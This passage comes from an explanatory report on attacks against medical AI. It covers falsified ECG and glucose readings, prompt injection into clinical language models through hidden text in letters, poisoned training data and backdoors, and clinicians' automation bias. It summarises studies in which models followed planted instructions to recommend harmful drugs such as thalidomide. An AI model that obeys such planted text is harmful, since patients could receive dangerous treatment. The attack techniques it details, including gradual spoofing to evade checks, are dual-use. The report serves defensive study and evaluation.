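The evidence for this motive is strong for billing codes and weak for images. The paper puts medical fraud at $250 billion a year, but its authors had found no advanced attacks on medical models by March 2019. Finlayson conceded in the FAQ that attacks on images were still hypothetical, having found no insurer or regulator that used image models for approvals. Finlayson also thought people were unlikely to use these methods to injure patients, and ranked them well below everyday problems such as a model being used on patients unlike those it was trained on.

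One proposed defence is for the scanner or camera to store a digital fingerprint of each image at capture. This would expose later edits but would not detect a favourable camera angle or a patterned sticker on the lens.

### Heart traces

An electrocardiogram, or ECG, records the heart's electrical signals as a line that rises and falls with each beat. Smart watches and implanted monitors can produce far more of these recordings than clinicians can review, so models increasingly sort them. Often, no person would see an altered recording unless the model flagged it.

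The standard attack on images works badly on ECGs because it adds small square steps that a heart would not produce. In 2020, Han and colleagues removed these steps by smoothing the changes. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, describe the resulting traces as plausible and still highly effective at causing errors.

Wiedeman and Wang tried to make a model less confident when its input might be false. They trained several models for the same task and pushed them to rely on different features of the ECG trace, partly by giving each one a different range of frequencies. An alteration that misleads one model is then less likely to mislead the rest, and when they disagree, the trace can be sent to a clinician. On two public collections of ECGs, this group of models gave better warnings under attack than ordinary groups did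 and remained accurate on clean traces. The experiments altered stored recordings, so they do not show that an attacker could alter the readings of a monitor on someone's body.

### Automated insulin delivery

Sending doubtful readings to a clinician is less practical when a device has to act every few minutes. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated insulin delivery system measures their glucose with a sensor under the skin, predicts how it will change, and adjusts the dose from a pump. The wearer may still have to tell the system about meals but does not approve each adjustment, so the adjustments run in a closed loop. Many of these systems use conventional control formulas instead of learned models, but a false reading can lead to a wrong dose with either.

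A simplified rule for correcting high glucose is:

extra insulin = (reading − target) ÷ fall in glucose per unit of insulin

Suppose someone's glucose is steady at a healthy 90 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50. They need no extra insulin. If an attacker changes the reading to 270, the dosing rule gives (270 − 110) ÷ 50 = 3.2 units. That dose is enough to lower glucose by 160, but the person's glucose is only 90. Without sugar or emergency treatment, they could have a seizure, lose consciousness or die.

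A false low glucose reading makes the system withhold insulin. Glucose then rises over several hours, and acids called ketones can build up to a dangerous level.

Dose limits reduce the first danger. If the pump can give no more than one extra unit an hour, 15 minutes of false readings add a quarter of a unit, and glucose eventually falls to about 78, which is harmless. After an hour of false readings it would fall to about 40, well below the 54 at which doctors consider low glucose serious. The limit gives the wearer time to notice symptoms or check with a finger-prick test, but it may not protect someone who is asleep. A stricter limit would give more time but slow the response to glucose that really is high. An upper limit on doses doesn't protect against a false low reading, because the harm comes from insulin the pump doesn't give.

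The system can also reject impossible readings, such as a jump from 90 to 270 in five minutes. An attacker could get around this check by raising the readings gradually, much as Han's team smoothed its changes to heart traces.

Researchers test false glucose readings on virtual patients, which are computer models of how the body responds to food and insulin, because giving a volunteer an overdose would be unethical. A simulation can show that certain readings lead a dosing program to give too much insulin. It is much weaker evidence of how often real patients would be hurt, since people who feel unwell or hear an alarm can eat sugar.

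Researchers have better evidence that outsiders can gain access to an insulin pump. In 2019 the FDA warned that someone nearby could connect by radio to certain older Medtronic MiniMed pumps and change their settings, and Medtronic recalled the pumps. The agency knew of no confirmed injuries. An attacker with this access could make the pump give too much insulin without falsifying any glucose readings.

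## Clinical language models: hidden instructions and poisoned training data

The hidden captions that misled image-reading models about tumours and surgery exploited a weakness in how language models handle any text. Doctors use these models to summarise records, look up treatments and draft letters, and a pilot in Utah uses one to renew prescriptions. Clinics therefore give them a lot of text, much of it from outside the clinic, and anyone who can write some of that text may be able to influence what the model produces.

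### One sequence of tokens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes by repeatedly calculating how likely each possible next token is:

P(next token | all the tokens so far)

The tokens so far include the developer's standing instructions, the doctor's question and any documents the software has attached. Special markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the developer's instructions more weight. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and the extra weight is a learned tendency that unusual wording can overcome. *What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) states that these models have "no formal way to tell instructions from data". A conventional database does have one, since a well-written program never runs the contents of a surname field as a command.

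Medical documents are full of instructions that a model should pass on, so training it to ignore every instruction in a document would not solve the problem. A surgeon's letter might read "stop warfarin five days before the operation". A false version, with the wrong drug or number of days, would look just as much like ordinary clinical writing.

### From a letter to a prescription

| Text the model reads | Who could plant something in it | What the model might write as a result |
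|---|---|---|
| Patient's message | The patient, or malicious software on the patient's computer | Advice, or a request to renew a drug |
| Referral letter | Someone at the sending clinic, or anyone who can alter the file | A summary in the patient's notes |
| Retrieved guideline | Someone with access to the guideline collection | A recommended drug or dose |
| Web page | Anyone who can publish one | An answer that cites the page |
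| Reply from another program | The program's maker, or an intruder | An order for a test or a drug |

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (2026) calls an attack direct if it comes in the user's own request. In an indirect attack, the text comes from another source, such as a letter, and the user may not know it is there. The possible harms include loss of privacy as well as wrong treatment. The paper warns that a poorly secured model with access to patient records could reveal who has HIV.

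Suppose a referral letter contains a line of white text on a white background, claiming that the patient tolerates a drug they are allergic to. A model summarises the letter, and the claim becomes an ordinary sentence in the hospital's own notes. Months later, a second model reads the notes and drafts a prescription. The sentence is now visible, but nothing shows that it came from outside the hospital. Staff can spread it further, because they often copy text from old notes into new ones.

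A doctor or pharmacist can still stop a bad prescription by checking the draft against the patient's history. If the software runs in a closed loop, sending prescriptions without approval, the hidden line can affect the patient's treatment without anyone having read it.

### 102 of 108 conversations

The best-known measurement of this danger is *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, published in JAMA Network Open in December 2025. Lee, Jun and colleagues tested three small commercial models in 12 invented medical conversations, in which a "patient" described a complaint, answered questions and asked for treatment. In the attacked conversations, a program added hidden text to the patient's third message. Some of this text made a plausible argument tailored to the patient, and some cited invented studies or guidelines.

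The researchers ran each conversation three times per model with the hidden text and three times without it. They counted an attack as successful if the model recommended the unsafe treatment in its fourth turn. They also checked whether the model still recommended it two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety.

| Model | Unsafe recommendation | Still present two turns later |
|---|---|---|
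| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |

Overall, 102 of the 108 attacks (94.4%) succeeded, compared with 4 unsafe recommendations in 108 conversations without hidden text. The attacks varied greatly in how much harm they could do. Five of the 12 conversations promoted red ginseng, for conditions from diabetes to rectal bleeding, and all 45 of those attacks succeeded. Excluding those attacks, the success rate was about 90%.

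The paper reports that 33 of 36 attacks (91.7%) succeeded in its most dangerous group of conversations, which included recommending thalidomide to a pregnant woman with nausea. Thalidomide causes severe birth defects. But the paper lists five conversations in that group, which makes 45 attacks, and four in the next group down, which makes 36. The results for the two groups were probably swapped, in which case the rate for the most dangerous group was 42 of 45, or 93.3%. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide all three times.

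Lee, Jun and colleagues then tried the thalidomide conversation on three larger models, five times each, using browser software to add the hidden text. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so four times.

Someone who controls a patient's browser could also rewrite the answer on the screen without involving the model. As with altered scans, corrupting the input is harder to detect than corrupting the output, because when the patient asks the model whether the bad advice is safe, its follow-up answers also support that advice. Still, the experiment is better evidence of how a model responds to hostile text than of how easily an attacker could deliver it.

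### Severe harm and milder harm

A model can follow planted instructions without endangering anyone, for example by citing an invented article to support correct advice. It can also recommend a lethal dose in a polite answer that ends with a disclaimer. A benchmark that measures only whether the model followed the planted instructions would count the invented citation as a failure and might miss the lethal dose.

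In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) grade each answer from 0 to 4 by how much it could harm a patient. They report the share of answers that score at least 2, which they call the attack success rate, and the share that score at least 3, the clinical harm event rate. Of their 9,697 cases, 1,226 are attacks. The rest are ordinary or ambiguous medical questions, which help show whether a defence makes a model refuse legitimate requests.

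They tested 13 openly available models, none of them among the strongest of 2026. In the indirect attacks, the hostile text was in a document the software retrieved to help answer the question. The table gives results for four of the models with no added defence.

| Model | Direct: moderate or worse | Direct: severe | Indirect: moderate or worse | Indirect: severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 79.1% | 68.7% | 59.4% | 1.6% |
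| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.0% | 86.6% | 59.4% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.6% | 67.2% | 56.2% | 26.6% |
| Meditron-70B | 97.0% | 94.0% | 81.2% | 53.1% |

Qwen and Llama had the same attack success rate for indirect attacks, but Llama gave severely harmful answers 24 times as often. A hospital that compared them only on attack success would find no difference. MedGemma and Meditron were still vulnerable despite their extra medical training.

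These figures are imprecise. They rest on 67 direct and 64 indirect attacks, so Qwen's 1.6% represents a single answer. Another language model graded the answers, and the scoring program could not parse about 27% of its verdicts. The researchers counted those verdicts as unsafe, a cautious choice that may have raised some of the direct rates considerably.

MPIB also assumes that the software has already retrieved the poisoned document. In a working system:

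chance of harm = chance of retrieving the document × chance of harm once retrieved

If one in ten relevant searches returned the poisoned document, Llama's 37.5% would fall to 3.75%. An attacker would try to make the document appear in more searches by writing it to match common questions.

### One model, four success rates

Other tests have produced much lower rates. In one, a language model wrote 160 hostile medical requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same model that recommended thalidomide in four conversations out of five, gave seriously harmful answers to only 11 of them (6.9%).

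In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it a third way, as an agent, meaning a model that can use other programs to carry out tasks. They built simulated workplaces in 14 fields, including medicine, and had an automated attacker refine its attacks over up to ten rounds. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent fully achieved the attacker's goal.

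| Test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Source of the hostile text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 160 requests to a medical chatbot | The user | 6.9% |
| Medical agent, honest user | Data or tools that the agent relies on | 51.7% |
| Medical agent, hostile user | The user, sometimes with planted text as well | 75.1% |
| Thalidomide conversation | Software in the user's browser | 80% |

The model is the same in every row, so the differences come from the attacks and from what the testers counted. Four successes in five conversations are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

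The 6.9% is an average over eight kinds of attack, six of which never worked. Impersonating someone with authority worked 45% of the time, and an attacker who learned this would stop using the other kinds. Many of the harmful answers were medically accurate but lacked the safety warnings a patient would need, unlike a recommendation to take thalidomide in pregnancy, which is wrong. The tested model also first graded its own answers, and doctors had not finished reviewing the 11 it had flagged.

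Chen and colleagues, by contrast, kept only attacks that had already worked on another model, GPT-5.1, so their rates measure how often those attacks also work on a new target. When they gave agents the same kinds of harmful goal without disguise, the agents almost always refused.

Repetition matters too. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* (2026) describes tests in which an automated attacker reads each reply and changes its next message accordingly, until the model breaks a rule or the attacker runs out of attempts. If every attempt had a 6.9% chance of success, independently of the others, then over 20 attempts the chance of at least one success would be

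1 − 0.931²⁰ ≈ 0.76

Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one request will often refuse a similar one. In the test of 160 requests, all 20 attacks that built up over several messages failed. Even so, a success rate means little unless we know how many attempts the attacker had.

Some newer models resist these attacks better. In Chen and colleagues' tests of indirect medical attacks, GPT-5.2 failed 48.2% of the time, while its successor GPT-5.5 failed 19.1% of the time with the same surrounding software. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model released in 2026, failed 65.9% of the time. A model's average across fields can also understate its failure rate in medicine. Sonnet 4.5 failed on 25.2% of indirect attacks across all 14 fields, about half its medical rate.

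### Hostile text without a command

Many defences look for text that gives the model orders. In medicine, an attacker can do without orders and plant a false opinion instead.

In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) added a single passage to the end of medical exam cases. In one case, the correct answer for a newborn exposed to HIV was a preventive drug. When the added passage cited expert consensus, the system recommended reassuring the parents instead. Existing defences could stop the attacks that gave explicit instructions, but even the best let through 31% of expert-consensus attacks on a system built on Qwen3.8-27B and 44% on one built on Llama-3.3-70B.

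Those systems use several copies of a model as a team of specialists that discuss each case. The teams did not consistently resist attacks better than a single model. With Llama, attacks succeeded in 60.9% of cases against a team and 52.2% against a single model. With Qwen, one team design did slightly better than a single model and another did clearly better, though attacks still succeeded against the second design about one time in five. The teams are prone to common-cause failure because all the specialists read the same false note and tend to make the same mistake, which a majority vote then confirms.

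Sakib and colleagues then gave the misled model the planted passage separately and asked whether the patient's symptoms and test results supported it. The model rejected the passage in 84–89% of cases. Their defence uses this ability. It sorts a record into findings, such as a temperature, and judgements, such as a diagnosis. It then checks the judgements against the findings, deletes any that fail, and has the system decide again. This cut the attack success rate against the Llama team from 60.9% to 7.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean cases. The defence was less effective against indirect attacks from MPIB, reducing harmful answers from the same team only from 33.3% to 19.9%. Because it relies on the findings as evidence, a convincing false test result would also be harder to catch than a false opinion.

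Asking a model to reason step by step does not replace a separate check. When Zhang and colleagues tried this with surgical images containing false text, one model's accuracy rose from 42% to 67%, but another's fell from 50% to 37%.

An attacker can also do harm by deleting text. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models pairs of guideline excerpts, one genuine and one altered, and asked which to trust for a particular patient. The models chose the altered one in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did worst when the researchers had removed a drug warning, choosing the altered version 61.7% of the time. When the researchers had inserted a command to override other sources, the models chose the altered version 43.8% of the time.

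The order of the excerpts mattered more than which model chose between them. The models picked the first excerpt in about 73% of decisions, so their accuracy was 82.3% when the genuine one came first and 36.7% when it came second. An attacker who gets a false guideline to the top of the search results would have a large advantage. But the task was artificial, because a real system would rarely choose between two nearly identical guidelines.

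Omissions are hard for people to notice too. Hauke and colleagues hid a "style guide" in hospital discharge letters that told the model to be reassuring. In one example, Google's openly available Gemma-3-27B turned a letter about a patient with kidney cancer into general reassurance that did not mention the cancer. Two doctors reviewed a sample of the answers and flagged almost none of the ones that left out diseases. A doctor who compared the summary with the letter would be more likely to notice an omission, but people use summaries mainly to avoid that work.

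The same team hid instructions to recommend nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug. One version worked in 35 of 50 letters, though the model's answers often revealed it by citing an "institutional prescribing note". Another version worked in all 50, and no answer mentioned an instruction. Without hidden text, the model never recommended the drug.

Hauke and colleagues also tried a detector that translates the model's internal activity into words and checks those words for signs of manipulation. It caught 98% of the style-guide attacks, compared with 4% for a detector that read only the answers. But it did worst against the nifedipine attack, the most successful one, catching only 7 of the 50 answers even though the attack had worked in all of them.

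### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, to test automatic prescription renewals. The company's system can renew a clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Axios described it as the first AI system with legal permission to take part in routine renewals in the United States.

In March, Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reported that the security company Mindgard had led Doctronic's public chatbot to produce unsafe medical output, including an excessive opioid dose. Mindgard said it had reported the problem twice in January to Doctronic, whose support system closed both reports while the flaws remained.

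Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, replied that the Utah programme has its own eligibility rules and safety checks, and that it excludes controlled drugs such as opioids "regardless of what appears in a conversation or generated note". If so, nothing a user types can authorise an opioid prescription, because drug eligibility does not depend on the language model. Mindgard had tested the public chatbot, not the Utah system, so its results do not show that an attack would get past those checks.

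The reply is less complete for the roughly 190 drugs that the pilot does cover. A fixed rule can check whether a drug is on the list, but not whether the patient has become pregnant or started fainting since the last prescription if the conversation is the only source of that information. A patient who wants a renewal may have a reason to leave such things out, even without meaning to attack the system.

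In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that the state had not told it about the agreement in advance. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed. They wanted the state to "immediately suspend" the pilot, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026), and argued that people with medical training should review such projects before they start.

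The state refused. It found that the system was "operating safely at the standard of care", according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing* reports that officials also said medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, and that in the first phase a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, wrote to the board urging strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

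As long as doctors' approval is required, it is a good answer to the board's safety concern. The Next Web's *Utah let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor* reports that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon, and that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme is a doctor. Results from the first phase would then be a weaker guide to the second, because doctors were catching errors in the first.

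### Poisoned training data

Hidden instructions affect a model only while it is reading them, but poisoned training data can affect its answers to everyone, even when the patient's message and records contain nothing suspicious. Developers train language models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, so an attacker may only need to publish false articles and wait for a developer to collect them.

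In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how much false text an attacker would need. They trained models from scratch on a public text dataset after replacing a small part of it with medical misinformation written by another language model. In one experiment, they replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines. The roughly 2,000 articles containing these claims cost $5 to generate and increased the model's harmful output by 4.8%.

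That effect is modest, but the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks. These consist largely of exam questions from across medicine, so wrong answers on one topic barely change the total score. A hospital that chose a model by its benchmark scores would not detect the poisoning.

The researchers proposed a filter that checks a model's answers instead of its training data. It picks out the medical claims in each answer, such as that a drug treats a certain disease, and flags any it cannot find in a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. The filter caught 91.9% of harmful passages, although about one in five of its flags was a false alarm. It might flag a new treatment that the database does not yet include. It would not notice a missing diagnosis, because it checks only the claims an answer makes.

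Alber's team expressed the attack as a share of the training data, but Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that one kind of attack takes roughly the same number of poisoned documents even in larger models trained on more text. They planted a backdoor, a hidden response that appears only when the input contains a chosen phrase. About 250 documents were enough for every model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of its training data.

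The two results are compatible. Training text contains many true claims about vaccines that counteract the false ones, and a larger collection contains more of both. A rare trigger phrase hardly occurs anywhere else in the training text, so there is little to counteract what the model learns about it from the poisoned examples.

The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, which a doctor would notice at once. The experiment does not show that 250 documents could teach a model to recommend the wrong drug whenever a particular hospital's name appears, or that the result would hold for much larger models. Developers also filter their data and train models further before release, which can remove or weaken a backdoor. Still, it is much easier to imagine an attacker controlling a few hundred web pages than a fixed percentage of the internet.

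Attackers can also poison a finished model later, when a company fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller dataset. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) studies this route. Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for people to check, but a contractor who prepares one can control a large share of it.

### Models from other companies

Few hospitals could afford to train a large language model, so most have to rely on one from an outside company, either directly or inside a product they buy. Omar and colleagues note that several medical centres are piloting health products from OpenAI and Anthropic that can draw on patients' data. A hospital that uses an outside model usually cannot inspect the training data, so it has to trust the developer to have kept poisoned data out.

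Building a medical product on a general model does not remove the model's weaknesses. In Chen and colleagues' medical tests, GPT-5.2 failed against 47.2% of indirect attacks in one company's agent software and 48.2% in another's. Changing the software made almost no difference, whereas replacing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.5 cut the failure rate by more than half. In this case, at least, only the model's developer could make the most effective improvement.

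A developer's update may also change how a model responds to hostile text, possibly for the worse, so a hospital that tested the old version would have to test again. Some developers let customers stay on a fixed version for a time, but those customers miss the newer version's improvements. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can decide when to change it, but it has to find and fix new weaknesses itself.

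If many hospitals use the same model, an attack that works in one will probably work in others, and an outage at the developer could affect them all at once. Using two suppliers protects against the outage better than against the attack, because attacks can transfer between models. Chen and colleagues' automated attacker had practised only on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, yet its indirect medical attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 65.9% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

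## People as the fallback

When an automated system fails, by accident or because someone attacked it, a person is usually supposed to step in. That person may have to notice the failure, as a pharmacist does when checking a model's suggested doses for errors. Doing the system's work once the failure is known, such as calculating doses by hand during an outage, is quite a different job.

| | Noticing a wrong answer | Doing the work without the system |
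|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to check before the answer takes effect | Enough to finish by a slower method |
| Information | Evidence that does not come from the system | Records and readings that survive the outage |
| Practice | Seeing errors often enough to expect them | Doing the task unaided often enough to stay good at it |

A reliable system gives people little practice at catching its errors or working without it. If it is right 99.9% of the time, its user encounters about one error in 1,000 cases, and if it rarely breaks down, people rarely have to manage without it.

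### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Automation bias is people's tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured it by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

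Two later experiments also compared readers by experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, reading each scan with and without AI. Some of the AI's findings were false. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment in Milan, led by Filippo Pesapane, in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, making them wrong but still plausible.

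| Experiment | Measure | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch's mammograms | Correct ratings after a right suggestion, then after a wrong one | 80%, 20% | 81%, 25% | 82%, 46% |
| Brain scans | Scans rated unremarkable without AI, then with a false AI finding | 63%, 23% | 60%, 47% | 63%, 63% |
| Milan mammograms | Shifted recommendations followed | 42% | 37% | 30% |

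Experience helped in all three, but to very different degrees. Even the most experienced of Dratsch's radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly after a wrong suggestion, while the false aneurysms did not sway the most experienced readers at all. One possible reason is that an expert can see that a supposed aneurysm is a normal branch of an artery, whereas a BI-RADS category is more a matter of judgement. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. The groups were also small, with 30 readings behind each brain-scan percentage and two radiologists in each Milan group.

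These experiments don't reliably show how often radiologists go wrong at work. Every mammogram in Dratsch's experiment came with a suggestion, so the results compare good advice with bad advice and do not show how the radiologists would have done alone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use and that no patient depended on the readings. The weakness is also not limited to advice from machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert.

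The Milan team also tested heatmaps, coloured overlays that show which parts of an image most influenced the model. With heatmaps, the radiologists followed 17.8% of the shifted recommendations, down from 36.1%. But they always saw the heatmaps in the last of three rounds, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The heatmaps may also have come from the unaltered model, in which case they could conflict with a shifted recommendation and reveal that it was wrong. Heatmaps would help less if an attacker had altered the scan itself, since they could then highlight the forged tumour.

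The team recommends that radiologists record their own opinion before they see the AI's, but their results only weakly support this as a defence. When radiologists read the image first, they still switched to the AI's wrong recommendation in 33.9% of cases, barely less often than when they saw the recommendation first. Recording first opinions would at least let a hospital count how often its staff change their minds.

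### Cancers the software did not mark

Software can also mislead people by marking nothing. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme examine 60 mammography cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the product missed and 14 false alarms.

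Of the 14 cancers that the product missed, the typical reader found about ten (71%) without AI and five to six (39%) with it. Eye-tracking cameras showed that readers fixed their gaze on these cases slightly less often with AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

Contrary to what automation bias predicts, readers did better with AI on the healthy cases it falsely marked, correctly clearing 39% of them, up from 21% without it. They were evidently willing to check a marked spot and reject it, but an unmarked image seems to have made them less suspicious. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers want manufacturers to concentrate on reducing missed cancers. Marking more spots also slows readers, who took 34 seconds over cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds over cases with none.

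Training may not be enough to prevent deference. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. According to Sánchez, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. For one group, the language model's advice contained serious errors in three of the six written cases. That group reasoned less accurately than the other, even though consulting the model was optional. The course may have reduced the effect without removing it, but the trial had no untrained group to test this.

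AI can still be worth using when people sometimes follow its mistakes. Sánchez reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women in which radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. That gain depends on the software being right much more often than it is wrong, and an attacker can make it wrong for a chosen patient.

### Errors chosen to escape notice

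Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of blatant errors and 30% of subtle ones. If half of a model's ordinary mistakes are blatant and half are subtle, the reviewer catches 60% of them. An attacker who plants only subtle errors cuts the catch rate to 30%, even though the reviewer is just as careful. These figures are illustrative, but the shifted recommendations in Milan were designed to be subtle.

An attacker can also choose when to plant an error, such as a night when a junior doctor is working alone. If the attacker changes the evidence along with the answer, a person who checks one against the other will only confirm the mistake. This happened to most of the radiologists who read forged CT scans.

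People also miss more targets as the targets become rarer, Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025). About 0.4% of women screened in North America have cancer, whereas a hospital might encounter a planted error once in 100,000 scans or never. Experiments in which almost a third of the suggestions are wrong give readers many more chances to become suspicious, so in this respect they may underestimate how easily a single planted error would get through.

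Ordinary errors recur, so somebody may notice the pattern if a model misreads every image from one scanner. But a person who handles one case at a time can miss even very frequent errors. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that a check of 38,455 hospital stays found the model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Staff could recognise a false alert at the bedside, but no single doctor could see what share of cases the model was missing.

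### Drivers taking back control

Drivers have much less time than radiologists. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton put 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph and signalled them to resume control in non-emergency conditions. Drivers who had been watching the road took a median of 4.6 seconds, in which a car at that speed covers about 140 metres. Drivers who had been reading took a median of 6.1 seconds (about 190 metres). The slowest took almost 26 seconds (about 800 metres).

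*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 studies, found that drivers took over faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were using a handheld device. But a driver who has taken the wheel may not yet be driving well. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

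Most takeover experiments measure response time from the moment the car alerts the driver to take over. A car that fails to recognize an altered stop sign gives no alert, because its software has detected nothing wrong. The driver has to notice the problem before taking over, possibly after hours of uneventful driving. A robotaxi has no driver, and its remote helpers may be slow to respond if many cars need them at once.

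### Colonoscopy after AI

The best-known evidence that people lose the ability to work without AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible adenomas on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors continued to do some examinations without it.

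In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they did so in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

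The study compares two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed to workload. Colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022 and the centres took more patients from waiting lists. Doctors in a hurry could find fewer growths without having lost skill. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which would have helped to test this.

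With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was also a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before the system arrived. A heavier workload or a change in the patients would explain why both rates were low. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that exposure to AI had weakened the doctors' unaided performance, and that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors already affected in this way. The study does not show which explanation is correct.

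Rates fell most at the two centres where they started highest. Chance may explain part of this, because an unusually good three months is often followed by an ordinary three months. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, although the study was too small to rule out an effect on cancer.

Even if AI caused the fall, three months is a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive because they were used to the software prompting them. The difference matters in an outage because a doctor could become attentive again within a day but might need weeks of practice to regain a skill. Sánchez's search found no other study that directly measured doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI, so loss of skill is plausible but not established.

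### Hospitals without their computers

Ransomware, malicious software that blocks access to computers until the victim pays, can cut a hospital off from its patient records, laboratory results and scans all at once. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) estimated the effect on patients by linking a database of attacks on US hospitals to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. An earlier version of the paper, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, identifies 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

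The researchers looked at patients who were already in hospital when an attack began, because the attack could not have influenced the decision to admit them. These patients tend to be sicker than those whose stays have ended, so their death rate would be higher even without an attack. To allow for this, the researchers compared the gap between the two groups at attacked hospitals with the same gap at similar hospitals elsewhere in the state:

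effect of attack = (death rate of patients present − death rate of earlier patients) at attacked hospitals − the same difference at other hospitals

Neprash and colleagues also adjusted for age, illness and treatment. They estimated that attacks raised the death rate by 1.27 percentage points, a 34% increase over the average of 3.74%. When they used hospitals that were attacked later as the comparison, the estimate was 1.40 points, or 38%.

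These estimates are uncertain. The first has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 2.1 points. Excluding the two largest attacks lowers it to 1.15 points, with an interval that just includes zero. The earlier version, which used slightly different methods, found only 0.77 points with the same kind of comparison group.

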